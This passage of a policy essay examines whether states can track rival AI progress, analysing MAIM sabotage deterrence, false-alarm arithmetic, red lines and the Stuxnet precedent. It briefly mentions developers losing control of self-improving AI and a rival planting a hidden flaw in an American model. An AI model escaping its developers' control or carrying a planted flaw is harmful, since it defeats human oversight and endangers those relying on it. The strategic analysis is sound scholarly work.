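backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In the replies Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public clues, halved a guess for one family of Claude models, from about 50,000 top-end chips' worth of compute to about 25,000. Another commenter inferred that covert projects must be easier than people had assumed. Nesov was less sure, since the most dangerous abilities may still need larger runs.

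Counting chips is still worthwhile. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments. A good count lets a foreign analyst estimate how much research a company can do, but not how good its models are. Kaplan's charts included three models that Anthropic had not released. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the newest of the three scored 186.3, against 179.4 for the best Claude model on sale. An analyst who judged Anthropic by its released models would have underestimated it by 6.9 points, more than the improvement from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

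METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October with a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A foreign government could therefore have counted Anthropic's chips perfectly and still missed the acceleration.

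Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of AI progress had not changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

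METR's estimate of 2 was uncertain even with inside access. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A spy agency would rarely have this much material, and would also have to worry that some of it was planted.

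### False alarms and missed advances

A government that tracks a rival's AI programme can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the government wrongly believes the rival is close to a decisive advance. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare sabotage, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. In a missed advance, the government fails to notice that the rival is close, perhaps because the breakthrough is a new model design that needs no unusual construction or purchases.

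False alarms are likely to be the more common error, even with good analysts, because decisive advances are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that American analysts review China's programme and a Chinese lab is close to a decisive advance in 1 review out of 100. The analysts rely on a warning sign that appears in 90 per cent of the real cases and 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 reviews, the sign would appear in 9 of the 10 real cases and 99 of the 990 others, so only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be real.

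In general, if b is the share of reviews in which the danger is real, s the chance that the sign appears when it is, and f the chance that it appears when it is not, then

P(real, given an alarm) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)].

Analysts could require two different signs before raising the alarm. If the second is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the 1,000 reviews would produce about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones, a far better ratio than with one sign. But analysts would miss about 2 of the 10 real cases instead of 1. The signs are also unlikely to be independent. A company that expands its cloud business will buy chips, put up buildings and use more power at the same time, so these three signs could easily be wrong together.

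A government might act on an alarm that is 92 per cent likely to be false. The odds are 11 to 1 against the danger being real, so acting makes sense to a leader who thinks a missed advance would be more than eleven times as bad as a needless attack, assuming the attack would work. A leader who expects the rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence could well think so. But a needless attack on a nuclear-armed rival might itself be a catastrophe, and then even a fairly reliable alarm would not justify attacking.

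A smaller share of alarms are false when the danger is more common. If a lab were close to a decisive advance in 1 review out of 5, the same single sign would be right about 69 per cent of the time. How leaders interpret a piece of intelligence therefore depends heavily on how likely they thought a breakthrough was before they saw it.

### Why thresholds for action are hard to set

A threshold for action, or red line, is a development in a rival's programme that a state says, or privately decides, will lead it to disrupt that programme. A nuclear test is a fairly clear threshold because it is a distinct event. AI improves in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war, so a rival can make a lot of progress without crossing an obvious threshold.

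A government could set its threshold for an attack in compute. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models their AI safety laws cover, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. Legislators can amend a statute when the technology changes, but a government that had threatened to attack at 10²⁶ operations would find it harder to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, because the rival might already have passed that level.

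Pretraining loss has a different weakness, which is that it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models improve by trial and error. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but scores only 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss.

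The speed of research is closer to what governments fear. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a threshold for it in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Whether a company has met this threshold can be unclear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while saying in a private version of the same report that the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

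In November Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed a separate early warning threshold. If a company with a written definition and all of its own records can be in doubt for months about whether it has crossed a threshold, a foreign government has little chance of recognising when a rival has done so.

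If a red line is public and exact, a rival can stop just short of it, or cross it and hide the evidence. Keeping the line vague does not solve the problem, because a rival that does not know where the line is cannot take care to stay behind it.

### MAIM's observability problem

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on states noticing a rival's bid for dominance early enough to sabotage it. AI Frontiers argues that they often could not. The proposal uses chips and data centres to measure progress, which the Anthropic evidence shows to be risky. It also assumes that states will have time to react, but a sudden breakthrough might leave only weeks or days. Intelligence agencies would have to watch at least a dozen American labs and several in China. Each side would also know that the other might attack on a mistaken belief, and would be tempted to strike first.

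Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that states must learn to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They also think spying on AI companies is relatively easy. In the far future, when AI development may need less compute and be less centralised, they think AI tools could help with verification. AI Frontiers replies that those tools do not yet exist and might arrive too late.

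A defender of MAIM could add that a state only has to notice that a rival has begun a huge effort to have AI improve itself, not measure its progress exactly. Many employees would know about such an effort. METR's work gives this some support, since a few people with good data and fifteen interviews found an acceleration that was hard to see from outside. A few well-placed agents might do the same. But even with the company's cooperation, METR could barely distinguish a slight acceleration from a tripling. Anthropic's models also kept improving. Its best internal model scored 175.8 in August, a new one scored 181.8 in September, while METR was still at work, and another scored 186.3 in November. A government can probably learn from espionage that a rival is speeding up, but it is much less likely to learn how many months remain.

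The two countries would also make different mistakes. According to AI Frontiers, China can track its rival more easily, because security at American labs is lax and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. Americans can learn much from the Chinese models that anyone can download, but they learn little about those that Chinese companies have not released. The United States is therefore probably more exposed to surprise by an unreleased model.

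### When tracking calms fears and when it feeds them

Good information about a rival can remove a reason for war, but it can also make the rival feel vulnerable. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that it had only a handful. Fear of a "missile gap" subsided in Washington, but American officials then announced their superiority in public. Historians often count the Soviet wish to make up for this exposed weakness among the reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

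Tracking a rival's AI programme could reassure a government, for instance by showing that an alarming new data centre is used mostly to answer customers' questions. But information about where a developer keeps its chips, which substation powers them and which engineers matter most could also be used to choose targets for an attack. The country being watched cannot know which use its rival intends. It also cannot easily tell whether a spy is trying to find out how advanced a model is or to steal it.

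A rival's natural response to the threat of sabotage is to hide its progress. AI Frontiers predicts counterespionage and perhaps disinformation that makes a programme look less advanced than it is. Chinese labs currently publish many of their models, and they would have good reason to stop if Washington used that openness to choose sabotage targets. Concealment would lead analysts to make more errors. If it raised the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 10 to 20 per cent, only 1 alarm in 23 would be real, even if analysts still caught as many real cases.

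Companies can also disclose information voluntarily, which reveals fewer targets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Together with the access Anthropic has promised outside evaluators, this could reduce guesswork in both Beijing and Washington. Commercial and strategic rivalry limits what companies will disclose. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and details about algorithms would be among the most useful both for judging its progress and for copying it. Disclosure can also alarm people. Within hours of Kaplan's article, 机器之心 published its account under a headline highlighting three generations of very powerful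 unreleased models.

### Is the uncertain period the dangerous one?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that long uncertainty is more dangerous than a fast race. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself frighten others who cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also hopes that AGI, once it arrived, would help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate. If she is right, slowing AI down could prolong the most dangerous phase.

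The arithmetic of false alarms partly supports her. With four reviews a year and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, five years of uncertainty produce about two false alarms, and ten years produce about four. But a slower pace gives analysts time to improve. If they halve the false-alarm rate, ten years also produce about two. They would also have longer to check each alarm. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment, and twice as much can change in that time if progress is twice as fast.

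Her nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty persisted after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis both came later. Satellites, a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and missiles that could survive a first strike did more to stabilise the relationship, and all of these took time to build.

Kreps also assumes moderate transparency, with governments able to track benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signals. She accepts that this may be hard to achieve, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could put itself at a disadvantage. The Anthropic evidence makes the assumption look even more doubtful, because progress there roughly doubled in speed and this did not show in the scale of training. Faster development may therefore reduce transparency, in which case the race she recommends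 would leave the uncertainty in place and allow less time to deal with it.

How much a slowdown would prolong the danger also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes 15 to 30 years, so a two-year delay would extend the uncertain period only slightly. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The same delay would then triple the wait. The objection that a slowdown prolongs the danger is more serious in that case, although the two extra years might also be the only chance to build better ways of checking on a rival's programme.

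The risk of misjudging a rival depends more on how AI development is slowed than on the delay itself. Countries that slowed down together and admitted inspectors would know more about each other's programmes, whereas secret sabotage would leave them knowing less. Chip controls are public, but they encourage smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, which make China's compute harder for American analysts to count.

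## Whether the threat of sabotage deters war or invites it

A government that cannot measure a rival's AI progress well may still threaten to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep the peace. Their case for MAIM has four premises:

1. If one state alone had superintelligence, its rivals' survival would be in danger.
2. The rivals can detect an attempt to build it, and can sabotage the attempt.
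3. They would do so rather than accept the danger.
4. Governments know all this, so they do not make the attempt.

If all four are true, the threat works without anyone carrying it out.

The responses they propose escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes, with wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI as a last resort. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that escalating gradually gives the target chances to back down. It also helps the attacker, who cannot know beforehand what will work and may find that a mild measure is enough.

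The proposal also includes measures to make this less dangerous. Governments would say in advance which projects they would disrupt and how. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and open them to inspection. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also want states to avoid drastic efforts to protect their AI projects from sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately accepted a similar vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation.

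### A forecast and a recommendation

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" and urges the United States to make clear that any rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation. Someone could accept the forecast and still think governments should try to prevent it from coming true.

Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurred its forecast with its recommendation. A defender of MAIM conceded in the comments that the paper could have been clearer. According to this defender, the forecast is that states can cripple each other's AI projects and have reason to. The recommendation is to keep the projects vulnerable as the technology changes, for example by agreeing to concentrate chips in large sites even if training no longer requires it.

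Oscar Delaney later rebuilt the argument for IAPS. He showed that people who prefer different outcomes should give governments nearly opposite advice.

| Subject | Advice from someone who prefers MAIM | Advice from someone who prefers an American race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | Build them in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity | Harden them and prepare to spread training over many sites |
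| China's fears | Make Beijing more aware of the dangers of a race | Reassure Beijing that the United States does not plan to crush it |
| Sabotage | Draw up plans for halting a rival's AI development | Promise severe retaliation against anyone who tries it |

A real government would be tempted to prepare to halt its rival's AI programme while hardening its own and promising retaliation. The rival would then face a threat it could not return, so the arrangement would not be mutual.

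### Does a monopoly on superintelligence threaten survival?

Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about a state that could invent and field new ones much faster than everyone else. They expect this advantage to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of AI research rather than assisting with it as it does today. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have reason for alarm.

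Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a large gap would open. They put China only about six months behind in 2025, and thought it could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Many of the benefits would take years to appear, because people must test discoveries and manufacture goods. If so, no one could gain total dominance at a single moment.

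A short lead is less reassuring if research speeds up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its research becomes ten times as fast, while the rival's pace stays the same. Three months later, the leader has made 30 months of normal progress and the rival has made 3, so the gap has grown to 33 months. If the leader's research only doubles in speed, the gap grows to nine months. METR estimated about a twofold speedup for Anthropic, so there is good evidence of acceleration, but not yet of a speedup large enough to leave a rival helpless.

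Deterrence depends on whether Beijing expects such a leap. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr wrote earlier in 2026 that most reports on official Chinese opinion describe a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI's effects become visible, so he thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If he is right, much of the fear that MAIM relies on has yet to develop.

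### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, objected early on that the threat is not credible. Each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all those in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Abecassis thinks smaller attacks would mostly cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a copy saved before it began. Malware that destroys chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and operators could cut the power before it spread far. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which hacking or even bombing stopped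 AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all this would take time and effort that a developer needs for research. Delaney adds that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States unwilling to trust the model with military work.

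These replies make a long delay plausible, but not a permanent halt. A state that relied on delay would have to keep sabotaging. Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the state might run out of methods as the victim learned to defend against each one.

Barnett and Scher use the name "Threat of Sabotage" for a world in which such threats keep AI weak. They think it can be stable only if states detect and stop a forbidden project before it is finished. Let d be the time a state needs to detect the project, r the time it needs to respond, and b the breakout time, which a country needs to get secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The condition is

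d + r < b.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might move too fast for anyone to identify it and react. Barnett and Scher suggest allowing more time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They add that security at AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, yet weak enough for a rival government to spy on and sabotage them.

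### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Leaders who are capable of sabotage might still not dare to attempt it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on American data centres would therefore carry some risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike would carry more. China's leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

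Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to defend MAIM. They answer the complaint that AI development has no clear red line by arguing that vague red lines also deter. US generals have indicated that they might respond to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody seems willing to test that threshold. This is a good argument about vagueness, but the red line in this example deters sabotage. If it works as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, China would also hesitate to sabotage American AI.

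The argument is stronger for the milder responses. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' computer systems and prepare to disrupt them, so the first steps need little political courage. Expectations can also change. In 1930, a peace that relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation would have sounded absurd. Delaney estimates that if China already expects an American monopoly to leave it powerless, there is about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months.

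Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, but Hendrycks and Khoja think that description fits the bid for dominance, and that the threat is self-defence. Their position might be reasonable for one government faced with an unmistakable bid. But if both governments adopted it, each would see its own sabotage as defence and the other's research as aggression.

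### Why the target might race anyway

Even a believable threat of sabotage deters a state only if holding back is better for it than going ahead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state that gives up its programme loses essentially what a successful attack would take from it, so it might as well go ahead.

To see how much this matters, let V be the value to a state of getting superintelligence first, and R the value of holding back. Let s be the probability that sabotage stops the attempt, and K whatever the state loses to sabotage beyond the project itself. A failed attempt then leaves the state with R − K, so racing pays if

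(1 − s)(V − R) > sK.

Sabotage deters only if s is greater than

(V − R) / (V − R + K).

If K is zero, this threshold is 100 per cent, so sabotage that might fail does not deter at all. Suppose V is 100 and R is 50. If sabotage inflicts an extra loss of 10 on the target, it must have more than an 83 per cent chance of success to deter. If the extra loss is 50, a chance above 50 per cent is enough.

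Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial convinces a state that its plan will fail, while punishment convinces it that it will end up worse off even if the plan succeeds, and is usually more likely to escalate. If sabotage can only delay superintelligence, denial is weak, and MAIM has to depend on punishments such as attacks on targets outside AI, which are also the responses most likely to start a war.

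The threshold also depends on R. If China kept racing after the United States had stopped, holding back might be worth only 10 to the United States, and with K still at 50 the threshold would rise from 50 to 64 per cent. A threat of sabotage therefore works better when the state making it also promises to stop racing. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage superintelligence, it would probably accept limits on its own AI as well. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, he expects the United States would escalate.

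Fear of a shared catastrophe may do little to slow a race to deploy AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two racing players who would both be ruined if either player's AGI went wrong. Each player expects the same loss from catastrophe whether it deploys first or second, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster does not slow the race. In the model, the race can slow if the player who deploys unsafe AI suffers a large extra loss alone, or if the winner has to share the prize.

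Sabotage could impose the extra cost, which is a point in MAIM's favour. But Tan's result applies to a race already under way, in which each player assumes that the other will continue. Tan contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from AI that escapes its makers' control outweighs the advantage of being first. The United States and China seem to be between these two cases, since they are already competing but can still talk about limits.

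Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if the threat of sabotage failed to stop a determined state, it would push that state towards less risky methods and make it spend resources on protection. They also argue that if the state ignored mild sabotage and refused to negotiate, it would confirm to its rivals that its intentions were hostile. But a state under attack would draw the same conclusion about its attacker.

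Delaney gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if China sabotaged its AI. He multiplies his three estimates (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) to get about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. These figures are one researcher's rough judgements. A refusal would not necessarily lead to war, but it would prolong a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

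### Attacking before any harm

Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack an AI programme before the programme has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with this description, and compare MAIM with US action against Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think it does not matter whether a victim could retaliate reliably or would know who had attacked it. The comparison with Iran is useful, but it leaves out the important danger of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

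A country whose nuclear submarines can survive an attack can wait to retaliate until it is sure it has been attacked, and its enemy cannot escape retaliation by acting faster. A country that relies on MAIM, however, has to act before its rival finishes building superintelligence because, as Mazarr points out, the rival could then use it to prevent the attack. A state that wants superintelligence can therefore escape the threat by working quickly or in secret.

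Suppose a project needs twelve months, and in each month the rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding and stopping it. The chance that the rival stops it at some point is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent.

| Project | Chance that the rival stops it |
| --- | --- |
| Twelve months, in the open | 72 per cent |
| Six months, in the open | 47 per cent |
| Twelve months, hidden well enough to halve the monthly risk | 46 per cent |
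| Six months, equally well hidden | 26 per cent |

In the earlier example, sabotage that imposed an extra loss of 50 on the target deterred it if the sabotage had a more than 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Under that threat, the slow, open project would not be worth starting, but each of the others would be. A threat meant to prevent a race could therefore lead a state to develop AI faster and hide more of its work.

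However, hiding a project slows it down, which is part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. If secrecy stretched the project from twelve months to eighteen, the chance of stopping it would be 60 per cent, and the threat would still deter. A developer that rushes is also more likely to lose control of its AI.

The leaders of the state making the threat also know that if they wait too long, they will no longer be able to stop the rival. They will therefore be tempted to attack on weak evidence, when signs of progress are already hard to interpret. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and colleagues note that the superpowers developed procedures for managing nuclear danger over decades, and that no such procedures exist yet for AI more capable than people.

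Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. Governments that fear domination might attack on the basis of poor intelligence even if nobody had announced a doctrine, and clear warnings could make that less likely. They also want MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to a system with better checks. The first point is their best argument, but its strength depends on whether governments already expect sabotage. Agreeing on warnings and limits would probably make Washington and Beijing safer if both do, but otherwise an announced threat would give them a new reason to hurry. In 2025 Abecassis asked why neither country was yet threatening more than export controls.

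### When the threat reduces the risk of war

A threat of sabotage can make a bid for superintelligence less likely, but it can also make each bid more likely to lead to war. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the threat there is a 50 per cent chance of a bid, and that one bid in ten leads to war. The risk of war is then 5 per cent. If sabotage raises the share of bids that lead to war to three in ten, the threat reduces the overall risk only if it brings the chance of a bid below about 17 per cent. The chance of a bid must fall further still if false alarms also lead to attacks on states that were not making one.

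Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under the threat of sabotage, and equally high under an American government project to win the race. They rate it as medium under something like the present situation and low under an international halt. These ratings are only judgements, and Barnett and Scher favour the halt, but the order is plausible. How dangerous the threat of sabotage looks therefore depends on whether the alternative is an all-out race for dominance or an agreement.

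*Against racing to AGI* takes a more favourable view of mutual deterrence because it slows both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up. But it also warns that AI may eventually improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage no longer works. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, and a dispute that might have begun with a corrupted training run would instead begin with an open attack on a nuclear power.

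The risk also depends on who makes the threat. Because China trails in AI, an American threat to sabotage Chinese projects today would not prevent a Chinese monopoly, and Beijing would see it as an attempt to secure an American one. China could comply only by staying behind. A Chinese threat against a fully automated American research project fits MAIM's logic much better. The United States could comply by slowing down, if it could be sure that China would slow down too. But President Trump has promised to keep the American lead, and he might find it politically easier to threaten retaliation.

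The most promising version would bind both countries and set limits well short of superintelligence. Abecassis suggests drawing red lines at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other countries can monitor more easily than research. Such limits would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, at least for a while. They would also help with a circular problem he found in MAIM. A government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

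If the two countries agreed to limits that both could check, sabotage would become a penalty for breaking the agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for something like this, and argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. Tan's analysis suggests that checking is not quite enough, because it slows development but leaves each side tempted to break the agreement near the end. Sharing the prize could reduce that temptation. MAIM's early critics would rather remove the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI systems resilient enough to discourage an attack.

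## Covert sabotage, blame and retaliation

Governments usually try to hide the sabotage they carry out, though they want rivals to know when they threaten it. If a Chinese training run fails and nobody can say why, leaders in Beijing have nobody to punish. If they find out but the Chinese public does not, they can choose not to retaliate without looking weak. Secrecy gives both governments a way to avoid a fight, which is the main reason to expect covert sabotage not to escalate to war.

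To end in open fighting, a hidden attack would normally have to pass through five steps. The conflict can stop at any of them.

| Step | What carries the conflict forward | Where it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Engineers realise that someone caused the damage | They take it for an ordinary fault |
| Attribution | Officials are sure enough of the culprit to act | Several states remain plausible suspects |
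| Public pressure | The news gets out and people demand a response | The government keeps the attack quiet, or people doubt the evidence |
| Retaliation | The victim does damage in return | The victim protests, imposes sanctions or just repairs its systems |
| Counter-retaliation | The first attacker hits back harder, and eventually one side uses armed force | The first attacker accepts the blow as the price of its operation |

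Governments sometimes skip the third step, pressure that leaders cannot ignore, and retaliate in secret. But war requires nearly all the other steps, so one operation may carry little risk even if no step before the last is unlikely. With invented chances of 70 per cent for discovery, 70 for attribution, 60 for pressure that leaders cannot ignore, 50 for damaging retaliation, and 5 for an exchange that ends in open fighting, the risk of war from one operation is about 0.7 per cent. Ten such operations, if independent, would carry a risk of about 7 per cent.

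### Blaming the right country

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. This once took decades. In July 1916 German agents blew up Black Tom, a depot in New York harbour that held munitions for Germany's enemies. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, includes the explosion among its examples of peacetime sabotage. An international commission held Germany responsible only in 1939. By then the United States had already fought Germany, mainly over submarine attacks on shipping.

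Investigators now identify attackers much faster, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI might make confident attribution impossible. That would make retaliation for any one attack less likely, but it would also tempt more governments to attack, since fear of getting caught is part of what deters them.

A victim that cannot prove who attacked it may also blame the enemy it most suspects. Delaney mentions in an analysis for IAPS that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. A well-hidden Russian operation could therefore start a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, as could an ordinary hardware failure at a tense moment.

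Jardine, Porter and Shandler, in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, tested how certain Americans want to be about who carried out an attack before they support retaliation. They asked 2,025 people to choose between pairs of scenarios. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources are 70 per cent certain that China carried out one attack and 40 per cent certain that Britain carried out another. Respondents were less willing to retaliate when the attacker's identity was less certain, but the effect depended on which country was suspected. A government accused on weak evidence therefore cannot count on the accusing country's public to demand better proof.

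### What Stuxnet achieved and how Iran answered

The best-known case of covert sabotage against a strategic programme is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers found it in 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, though neither has admitted doing so.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant. This type of centrifuge often breaks, but Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that the losses were higher than normal and that Stuxnet could explain them. Their employer, the Institute for Science and International Security (2010), could only infer what the attackers wanted. The attackers failed if they hoped to destroy the whole plant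 quickly, but they may have succeeded "at least for a while" if they wanted to break a limited number of machines, set the plant back and stay hidden. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Estimates of the delay differ widely:

- The same institute concluded in February 2011, in a report that Iran Times quotes, that Stuxnet had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months and slowed the plant's expansion. It had not delayed the growth of Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium.
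- Officials in the Obama administration put the setback at eighteen months to two years, as David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012. Other experts, inside and outside the government, were sceptical.
- Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it could then fix. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her evidence from international inspections, which showed that Iran had more centrifuges and enriched to higher levels after the discovery than before.

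The estimates partly measure different things. Iran lost roughly one in nine of the 9,000 centrifuges that Dawn reports it had at Natanz. The loss mattered more than that fraction suggests, because the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. But Iran found more materials, and had installed about 19,000 by late 2013. Iran already wanted to expand, so Barzashka's figures do not show that Stuxnet caused this growth, but they make it hard to believe that the damage lasted.

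Iran responded to Stuxnet by tightening security rather than using open force. In 2012, Iranian hackers attacked American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. American officials often describe these attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet, although Iran denied responsibility and was also under heavier sanctions by then. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how cyber operations might worsen a crisis between the United States and China, the attacks on the banks did little harm. The hackers who hit Aramco had first spent months inside its network. The best-known reprisals came two years after Stuxnet was discovered, and one of the victims was a company in a third country.

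The conflict over Stuxnet went through four of the five steps and stopped short of war. But Iran was much weaker than its suspected attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The sabotage also left the underlying dispute unresolved, and the United States and Israel launched air strikes on the same nuclear programme in 2025. An eighteen-month delay would matter more in AI, because the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than that.

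### Why cyber operations seldom lead to open force

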